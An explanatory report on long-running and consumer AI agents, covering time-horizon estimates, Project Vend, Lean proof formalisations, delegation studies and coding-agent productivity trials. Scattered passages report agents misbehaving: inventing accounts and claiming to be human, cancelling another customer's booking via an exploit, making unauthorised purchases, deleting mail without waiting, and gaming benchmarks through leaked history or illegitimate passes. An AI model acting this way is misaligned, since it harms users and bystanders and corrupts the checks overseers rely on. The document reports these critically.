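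Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extends a straight line on METR's chart may be treating unequal steps in difficulty as equal.

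### From even odds to dependable work

Few buyers want an agent that fails half the time, so it would help to be able to convert a 50% horizon into a more dependable one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would take. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then:

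chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Success halves with each additional horizon, from 50% at h to 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success this gives about 0.32h, and for 99% about 0.015h. An agent with a five-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, would have these limits:

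| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one rationale for a constant failure rate: a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is the compounding-error argument with minutes of human work in place of steps, and it has the same weaknesses.

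METR's 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's report.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Best public models (February–March 2026) | about 12 h | 3.9 h | about 1.5 h |
| Unreleased models (February–March 2026) | 16 h or more | 5.2 h or more | 3–4 h |

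The margins of error are too wide for any single row to be conclusive. If the true 50% horizon in the second row were five hours, near the bottom of METR's range, the constant-rate model would predict an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, about what METR reported. But Metavert finds the same pattern across a number of models, with 80% horizons four to ten times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

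Ord has since dropped the assumption. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the failure rate probably falls the longer a task continues. The revised formula adds one number, K:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

When K is 1, this is the original model. When K is below 1, the agent does worse than the original model predicts on tasks shorter than its horizon and better on longer ones. The 12-hour and 1.5-hour figures correspond to a K of about 0.55. At that value, an agent would have a 36% chance of completing a 24-hour task, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate.

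A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. GPT-5 always failed at a third of tasks near its horizon and always succeeded at another third. An agent that has got through the first few hours of work is probably on a task it can do, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to know which jobs suit the agent than how long they are.

At high success rates, the formulas give results too far apart to be useful. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under a constant failure rate, 18 seconds under Ord's revised formula and 44 seconds on METR's own curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

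### When longer projects are no harder

All these calculations assume that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for an agent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, its collection of paid freelance projects. It grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

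A time horizon makes no sense for results like these. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. If its success rate is about the same at every project length, the curve never crosses 50%, so there is no horizon to report. If its success rate rises with length, the formula implies that the agent does best on the longest projects. The Center for AI Safety therefore kept reporting the share of projects completed.

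Its explanation is that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, but agents still can't do either well. Some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours take agents only a few minutes.

Length may still matter despite this finding. Half the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours, so the index contains few of the short tasks on which METR's agents do best. Fable 5's 38 successes also leave few in each group, and a success rate that is already low can't fall much further. Mixing fields could also hide an effect of length. If the short projects came mostly from fields where agents are weak and the long ones from fields where they are strong, the overall trend could be flat even though longer projects were harder within each field.

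An agent has no single time horizon for all work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so the same agent might complete a day's programming and fail at a five-minute task of another kind. A company can infer almost nothing from a 12-hour horizon in software about how long an agent can work on its brochures.

The gap may be large even for technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR didn't measure the METR-style estimates, which were derived from the models' scores on a general index of capability. Part of the gap could come from that conversion, and part from the companies'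 own definitions of a task and of success. Still, a factor of 33 is hard to explain entirely that way, and the gap is in the direction you would expect from METR's own warnings about messy work.

### Running a shop for weeks

Some jobs have no set end. Most of a shopkeeper's many small decisions would take a person only a few minutes, but last week's prices and promises limit what is possible this week. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on long-running work, gave an agent such a job in *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions described it as the owner. It could search the web, send email and chat with customers, who were mostly people at Anthropic, and Andon Labs provided support.

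The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account on the payment service Venmo. On 1 April it claimed to be a person in a blazer who could deliver orders by hand, and it sent security panicked messages.

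All of these mistakes could have happened in less than a month. A chatbot can invent an account number in its first reply, for example. But nobody was checking each reply, so a bad price could keep losing the shop money. The customers also had a reason to look for weaknesses, since every discount they talked the agent into saved them money, whereas METR's tasks don't include anyone who gains when the agent fails.

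For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to three locations. They gave the agent a system for tracking customers, a view of its stock and better web search. They also added two other agents, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash and Clothius, which made merchandise. *Project Vend*, a summary of this phase, reports better sourcing, more disciplined pricing and some profitable merchandise. One progress note had the business at $2,649.20 against a third-quarter target of $15,000, or about 18%. The note doesn't show whether the shop later reached its target or made a profit after paying for the model.

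The improvement shows that the first shop's losses were avoidable, but it's unclear what fixed them because the model, the tools and the management all changed. Seeing what an item cost may have improved the agent's price discipline as much as the better model did.

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage a vending business. A simulation can put many models through the same conditions, which can't be repeated exactly in a real shop. But simulated customers are only as devious as their programmers make them, and Anthropic's employees were very devious customers. IntuitionLabs describes a later project, Andon FM, in which models run a radio station, and reports that Andon Labs ultimately wants to build organisations that operate without humans in the loop.

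Both phases of Project Vend used older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, more than a year before Claude Fable 5.2, so the shop's record is weak evidence about what a current agent would do with the same stock and customers.

### Two very long proofs

The most impressive long projects by agents so far are in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

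Dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic got the project working again by moving it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent can use the graph to choose what to prove next without remembering what dozens of others have done. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language,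 so agents can find and reuse earlier results. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, explains that the platform organises the work into "missions" that people and agents can tackle in parallel.

In October the company Axiom Math finished an even larger project, translating the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People were more involved this time, with engineers and mathematicians directing the agents. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint that the agents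 received at the start.

Nine days after that announcement, Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Such projects don't always need a laboratory's budget. In three days, Anthropic's researchers formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes using three personal subscriptions.

Neither of the two large projects shows that a single agent can stay on course for weeks. The Fermat agents proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days, or nearly two a minute, using an average of about 200,000 tokens on each. Some of those theorems weren't needed in the final proof. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. The Fermat proof was harder to divide, since its theorems build on one another and somebody has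 to choose useful intermediate statements. But once Prove2Me had recorded those statements, agents could work on many of them separately. A human mathematician had also already found the route to the proof.

### What the proof checker contributed

A likely explanation for this success is that Lean checked the agents' work at every step. When a proof failed, the agent could try again, losing only time and tokens. If nothing had caught mistakes, and each of the 29,500 theorems had independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance of a sound proof would have been about 5%.

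Claudius had no such help. When it sold a tungsten cube below cost, the sale went through and the customer was pleased. The loss appeared later in the shop's balance, mixed with its other sales, and by then the cube was gone. Freelance clients also judge the work only after it is finished, and agents on the Remote Labor Index couldn't ask for feedback at all.

Axiom's project provides more direct evidence. The proof checker Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published mathematics, including one in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project had to find another route. Without a checker, agents might well have copied a flawed argument that had convinced human readers.

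However, the checker can't be the whole explanation, because the first Fermat attempts failed even though the agents were already writing in Lean. The agents could use the checker to verify a proof, but they needed the graph to see which theorem to prove next and whether another agent had already proved it. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so Anthropic used a separate comparison to confirm that its agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem itself and not a similar statement.

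The comparison with the shop is also flawed because the Fermat agents used a newer model than either phase of Project Vend, had a known proof to follow and faced no customers trying to outwit them. METR's November update allows a fairer comparison because it covers tasks with and without automatic checks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the gains on checkable tasks had not fully carried over to work that depends on judgement. Training may be part of the reason, since developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program more easily than for a good research idea.

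Automatic checks also vary in quality. In METR's May report, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review, according to Metavert. A test that an agent can pass without doing the work may reward cheating on a long job. Lean is much harder to cheat because it checks the reasoning itself, but few businesses have anything like it.

Some could still copy part of the method. A shop's software could refuse any sale below cost, which would have prevented the losses on tungsten cubes regardless of which model was used. Decisions about what to stock are harder to check, because their results aren't known until the goods sell or go unsold.

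## Delegation: what happens when ordinary users hand over a task

Delegating a task means passing on a goal along with limits that the person hasn't stated, whereas a command contains everything needed to carry it out. "Move my booking to Friday's 7:10 flight" is a command, and an agent that does exactly that has succeeded. "Book me a holiday" is a goal, and an agent could meet it literally by booking a week in an airport hotel in February, which is probably not what the user wanted. No program can check whether a holiday is the one its buyer had in mind in the way that the proof assistant Lean can check every line of a proof.

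### What "book me a holiday" leaves out

| Left unsaid | What the agent can do about it |
|---|---|
| Dates and companions | Check the calendar, and ask if several weeks are free |
| Budget | Ask, because a wrong guess could cost hundreds of dollars |
| A direct flight, or a cheaper one with a stop | Infer it from past trips, and confirm before paying |
| One bed or two | Ask |
| Museums or beaches | Guess, because the user can easily change the plan |
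| No deposits that the user can't get back | Assume that this applies |

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an agent that asks about everything saves little. Guessing makes sense when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time or money it would lose, is less than the burden of answering a question. Suppose an agent is planning a trip and each question takes the user 30 seconds to answer. If one guess in five about museums is wrong and each mistake takes two minutes to fix, guessing takes 24 seconds of the user's time on average, slightly less than asking. But a 5% chance of choosing the wrong dates for a non-refundable $600 fare costs $30 on average, so the agent should ask.

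Some limits are so obvious that users don't think to state them. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* describes an OpenClaw agent that was trying to move its user up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the reservation system and cancelled another customer's place.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

The most detailed evidence on how beginners delegate comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), a study by three Carnegie Mellon University researchers. ("Johnny" is a stock name for the non-technical user in such research.) They first reviewed 102 products marketed as agents, found through product directories and web searches, leaving out tools for specialists, such as Cursor.

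The study's web page, *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), sorts the products into three overlapping categories: 31 orchestration agents, which operate other software for the user; 33 creation agents, which make things like slides and websites; and 87 insight agents, which gather and analyse information. The 2025 version counts somewhat differently, with 98 products offering information retrieval alone. Most of the products were therefore marketed for finding things out, while fewer than a third were marketed for operating software for the user, as booking a holiday requires.

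The researchers then watched 31 people in the United States use Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, though 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than the average person. Each had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three:

- plan a three-day holiday with flights, accommodation and activities
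- make slides for a ten-minute talk
- decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development

The 31 participants made 62 attempts, 33 with Manus and 29 with Operator. The researchers report that participants generally completed both tasks "with a reasonable degree of success", doing best at the holiday task and worst at the budget task. Although the researchers had deliberately picked tasks they knew to be simple and doable, 14 participants ran into at least one operational error, and some needed the interviewer's help to get past it.

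Participants also rated each product on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Budget | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

These are good scores, and people were impressed even when they couldn't finish the task. One said that making the slides without Manus would have taken "days or weeks". Making slides with Manus received the highest usability score in the study, yet almost none of the people who did so were ready to present them without editing, because the slides had too much text or poor images. The researchers acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm may also have been due to novelty.

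They identified five barriers to delegation:

- People couldn't predict what the agents would do. Some entered only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, and the agent took that step for the whole job. When Operator asked one participant to sign in to Google Slides, she thought it was "throwing the job back at me".
- The agents presumed trust that they hadn't earned. One planned a trip without asking whether the traveller wanted one bed or two. Another participant didn't want to hand over a Google password.
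- They didn't adapt to how people like to work. A man who requested slides about bats got a series of photographs with hardly any text, as if he were an expert who could talk over them.
- Communicating with them was tiring. Manus produced a log of its actions faster than people could read it. In the other direction, people struggled to put their own preferences into words, such as how they weigh frequent-flyer miles against stops and departure times.
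- The agents didn't recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying slide-making websites that it couldn't control, and Manus recommended courses that didn't exist.

Both products date from early 2025. Newer agents are faster and recover from errors much better, so the freezing and circling are probably less common now. The problem with the beds may well persist, because a better model still can't take into account a preference that nobody has told it, and can only get better at detecting when it needs more information from the user.

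### From Operator to the always-on assistants

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A year later, it released ChatGPT Work, which it describes as extending Codex's abilities beyond coding to work across apps and files.

Several companies put agents into web browsers. When Josh Miller, the chief executive of The Browser Company, announced a browser called Dia, he predicted that web pages would increasingly "become tool calls with AI chat interfaces", as Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin* reported. OpenAI built a browser called Atlas, and two of its developers had previously worked on Google's Chrome, according to Every's *Inside OpenAI’s Agentic Browser, Atlas*. Anthropic added a browser to its desktop agent Claude Cowork in August 2026. Chrome still had close to 70% of web traffic in July 2026, according to Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting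 Google Out of the Equation*. That figure doesn't measure agent use, because agents can also run inside Chrome as an extension.

The always-on assistants that followed OpenClaw in 2026 go further in trying to learn what users leave unsaid. They include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Instinct, a personal agent that people reach by text message. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch post, says that each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns its owner's preferences and standards over time. An assistant that remembers last year's holiday would need to ask fewer questions about this year's. But it needs access to a lot of private information before it becomes useful, which makes the trust problem harder.

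Agents used for work have grown fastest. By June 2026, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers. Johnston and colleagues found that, over a four-week period, 17.3% of active users with business accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts.

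### Four rides in a week

Sellers have demonstrated shopping and travel errands since Operator's launch, when OpenAI named DoorDash, Instacart and Uber as partners. The companies that receive the orders have now published some figures. Uber and Uber Eats handled about 320 million rides and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Uber's finance chief told investors on 4 November that outside AI agents accounted for four of the rides and about 500 of the deliveries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). That is about one order in 635,000.

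DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total". Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number from Muse and Instinct "very non-material".

Uber's figure counts completed trips that came from other companies' assistants, as the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 points out in *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026). Uber didn't say how many requests failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Some of the trips may not have been fully delegated, because ChatGPT and Claude both send the user to Uber's app for the final booking.

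The count could also be too low. *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) reports that Muse's web browsing appears as its user's own activity, so a company may mistake an agent's order for a customer's. But even if Uber missed 99 of every 100 such orders, the true number would be about 50,000, or one order in 6,300.

A better excuse for the low numbers is that the newest products, Muse and dots, had launched only in September, and dots still required a $200-a-month subscription on October 31. But Muse was free, and Mark Zuckerberg had promoted it heavily as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp.

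### "The general public dgaf"

The debate about weak uptake began before these figures came out. In August 2026 Miller wrote on X that the technology was in theory ready to transform how people work and live, "but alas the general public dgaf" (doesn't care at all). According to Forward Future, Maxwell Zeff discussed the post in *Model Behavior*, WIRED's AI newsletter. Miller proposed more products that do something people want without making the agent visible. Dia's morning brief, for example, uses an agent to put together a to-do list, but its readers don't need to know that.

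Zeff noted that Miller sells such a product and so has a commercial interest in this view, but agreed that few agent products suit the average consumer. Newport's *Who Asked For This?* quotes the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who writes more bluntly that normal people aren't "trying to automate every single part of their lives".

Paras Chopra, who runs the research lab Lossfunk, thinks the obstacle is delegation itself. He compares using an agent to managing a junior employee, a skill that he says most people have never had to learn. In Inverted Passion's *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely*, he proposes this formula:

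net value of delegation = work avoided − discovery − briefing − supervision − recovery − perceived risk

Discovery here means working out what to hand over, and recovery means fixing what goes wrong. Chopra expects agents to succeed by staying out of sight behind interfaces that people find simple, which is close to Miller's conclusion.

Nest is more hopeful. In *Where chatbots end agents begin*, he argues that agents used to require technical skill and that easy desktop apps are only a few months old. He cites a Salesforce survey from early 2025 in which 44% of US consumers said they would use an agent as a personal assistant. This is weak evidence of demand, because Salesforce sells agents and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to using one. His point about timing is stronger, because most people have had little chance to try the easier products.

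### Why people keep their errands

Poor ability explains some of the weak uptake. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September that agents still had trouble browsing by themselves. But failed attempts can't account for Uber's numbers. Even if agents had failed at 99 of every 100 orders, people would have tried only about 50,000 times that week, so hardly anyone was trying. Johnston and colleagues make a related argument that if Codex adoption depended only on what the model can do, usage would be similar wherever the same model is available, which it isn't. However, people may avoid agents because they expect them to fail, and that expectation could persist after the agents improve.

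Blocking by websites is an obstacle for agents, but it explains little about Uber or DoorDash, since both let outside assistants connect to them. It matters more at other companies. In the second week of November, United Airlines announced a ban on agents making bookings for customers. According to Dellinger (2026), in *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet*, the airline cited privacy, unwanted transactions, and an agent's inability to confirm on a passenger's behalf that a bag contains no explosives. Other companies have gone to court over agents on their sites.

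Distrust probably keeps many people from connecting a bank card or an inbox to an agent, and they have some reason for it. Operator made a purchase its user hadn't authorised. An OpenClaw agent began clearing out an inbox after losing the instruction to wait, as its owner explained in a post quoted by Willison. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers want to know how an agent will use their card details before they share them. Still, distrust alone doesn't explain why people who already use these agents so rarely order a ride with them.

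The best explanation for the ride and delivery figures is that these errands are too small to be worth delegating. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats. Under Chopra's formula, if a user spent 15 seconds typing the ride request and 20 checking the pickup point and fare, those steps would use up 35 of the 50 seconds saved. If one order in 20 went wrong and took five minutes to sort out, recovery would add an average of 15 seconds, cancelling the rest of the saving even before counting any perceived risk.

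The result changes with a bigger job. Rebooking 20 conference speakers at 15 minutes each takes a person five hours. Suppose that briefing the agent takes 20 minutes, checking takes two minutes per speaker, and one booking goes wrong and takes half an hour to fix. Delegating then takes an hour and a half and saves three and a half hours. Offices have many more jobs like this than households do, which fits the much higher use of Codex in business accounts.

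Planning a holiday also takes hours, but users may gain little from handing it over. Chesky says that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that choosing where to stay is part of the experience. That claim suits Airbnb, which wants people to browse its site, and the company plans to release its own trip-planning agent early in 2027. But the claim is consistent with the Carnegie Mellon study, in which many participants wanted to pick their own flights.

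People may be more willing to use AI for one tedious part of a job than for the whole job. Uber Eats has a feature that fills a basket from a photo of a grocery list, and Uber's CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi, said these baskets are roughly twice the average size. People with long lists would probably have filled bigger baskets anyway, but they also save the most typing by using the feature.

An agent would be most welcome for long, unpleasant errands such as cancelling a subscription or disputing a bill, but these may also be the errands where businesses have the least reason to let one in. The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026), a collection of user complaints, includes one about an agent that ran into a website's bot defences while trying to cancel a subscription. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but the writer Cory Doctorow gives a reason to expect more of it. He argues,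 in Forward Future's summary, that some companies profit from keeping information hard to reach or compare, so they have little incentive to redesign their systems for a customer's agent.

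## Net benefit: coding agents and the cost of checking their work

An agent's net benefit is the time it saves minus the time a person spends instructing it, checking its work and repairing its failures. An agent that orders a ride can save hardly any time. Coding agents can save much more because programmers give them jobs that would otherwise take hours, but checking the code properly can also take hours.

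### The break-even point

Suppose a task takes a person D minutes to do alone. Someone who uses an agent always spends C minutes instructing it and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person spends R minutes clearing up what it left behind and then does the task by hand. On average, the agent saves time only if

D > C + (1 − p)(D + R)

The difference between the two sides is the net benefit per task:

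net benefit = pD − C − (1 − p)R

This is zero when the success rate is

p = (C + R) ÷ (D + R)

Two programming tasks that each take two hours by hand can differ in how long an agent's work takes to check. The first is to upgrade a library in a program with good tests. The tests show within minutes whether the program still works, and the programmer can delete a failed attempt. The second is to change how a shop's old, untested software calculates partial refunds. The programmer has to read every line and work through awkward cases, and a failed attempt is harder to untangle.

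| | Library upgrade (easy to check) | Refund rules (hard to check) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand (D) | 120 min | 120 min |
| Instructing and checking (C) | 10 min | 60 min |
| Clearing up a failure (R) | 5 min | 60 min |
| Break-even success rate | 12% | 67% |
| Net benefit at 50% success | 48 min saved | 30 min lost |
| Net benefit at 80% success | 85 min saved | 24 min saved |

An agent that fails half the time is well worth using for the upgrade but wastes time on the refunds. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, even an agent that never fails saves no time.

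The formula holds only if the check catches every failure. A programmer who skimmed the refund code could cut C to ten minutes and seem to save a lot of time, but could miss an error that gives customers the wrong refunds.

The formula also leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is often small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A run that read two million tokens and wrote 50,000 would cost at most $18, which a developer paid $150 an hour earns in about seven minutes.

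### Devin, then and now

After Cognition launched Devin in 2024, the research company Answer.AI spent a month giving it real work. Its report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), lists 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results across 20 tasks. With so few tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

One of the successes had a clear net benefit. Devin took about an hour to copy data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, but this required only a few minutes of a person's attention. On another task, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a check for conflicts between what users typed and what the database held, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. If "several" means three, using Devin tripled the time the task took.

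Devin could also be slow to recognise that a task was impossible. The team asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support that. Devin tried for more than a day and invented features that Railway doesn't have.

Johno Whitaker, one of the team, concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he could do them faster himself. He expected it to fail at larger tasks, where it might have saved him time. In the formula, D was too low for the small tasks to justify the time spent checking, and p was too low for the large ones.

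The Answer.AI team couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, so they couldn't limit it to those. None of the nine tasks that involved existing code succeeded. Three of them used nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on but Devin never used well, so a team with more common tools might have had somewhat better results.

A programmer at the AI company Liquid AI had similar results at first. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes ten tasks that cost $212 in total and produced one complete success and one partial success. Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. Four months later, *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) advised users to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of the work and to break big functions into smaller ones that Devin could test.

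A customer can sensibly keep paying for an agent that seldom finishes a task if its failed attempts leave enough useful work. If a failed attempt leaves 40% of a two-hour task done, the person needs only 72 more minutes, and R is minus 48. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 20 minutes, and one attempt in ten succeeds completely, the task takes the person about 85 minutes on average instead of 120.

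Devin has changed a lot since those trials. According to Cognition's website in autumn 2026, *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin starts its own Windows, Mac or Linux machines, tests programs in a browser, and records itself clicking through what it has built. Cognition also says Devin can split a big job among several agents and start work when an automatic test fails, and promises that it "won't stop until the PR is ready to merge" (merging a PR, or pull request, means accepting it).

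In September 2026, ChangeRadar's price tracker *Windsurf · Devin* listed a free plan, individual plans at $20 and $200 a month, and a team plan at $80 a month plus $40 for each developer. The cheapest paid plan still cost $20 on 5 November, according to *Devin Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

In its 2025 "performance review" of Devin, Cognition, which sells Devin, reported that the share of the agent's pull requests that customers merged had doubled in a year. It also reported that at Litera, a customer, tests covered 40% more of the code and rounds of re-testing became 93% faster. Cognition chose these examples, and a merge rate doesn't show how much a person had to fix before merging.

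Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, has tried nearly every Claude model inside Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (July 2026), he says Claude Fable 5 is the first he would trust to leave running overnight. Both companies gain from praise of the new model, but his remark implies that for more than two years after Devin's launch, he wouldn't have trusted any Claude model to do that.

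### METR's trials

Users can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, so developers couldn't skew the comparison by saving AI for the tasks it was best at. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

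Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

These developers were hard to help. They already knew their code, so D was low, and mature projects have high standards, which makes checking more work. The tools are also long out of date. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thought that the models released soon afterwards needed far less guidance. He had also kept tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the benefit.

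METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

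METR itself considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, even at $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably put some people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Participants who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

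Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she withholds the 20-hour task, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI would cut her work on all ten tasks from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but says the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. Some online posts misreported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, an error that *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at about 20%, using values its author deliberately chose to favour AI. That estimate is a useful check on much larger claims, but no reanalysis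 can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

In a May 2026 survey, METR asked people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ because someone may use a fast agent to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Their answers can be far off, as they were in the 2025 trial.

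### Tests that stopped measuring

Automatic tests make code easy to check, but only if passing them means the code is good. For about two years, developers of AI models measured progress mostly with SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of the software bugs in SWE-bench. An agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the task never mentions.

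A harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had a different flaw. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original set-up left each project's full change history on the agent's machine, where agents could exploit it. The Center hid the history and blocked internet access.

Even a sound test of this kind checks only whether the code works. METR found in experiments that models with high scores often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would not accept, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure acceptance directly. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what they would require before merging a change.

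Some of the requirements are blockers. A change that violates one scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the available points. Besides running ordinary tests, FrontierCode checks whether the agent changed only what it needed to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty program to confirm that they fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

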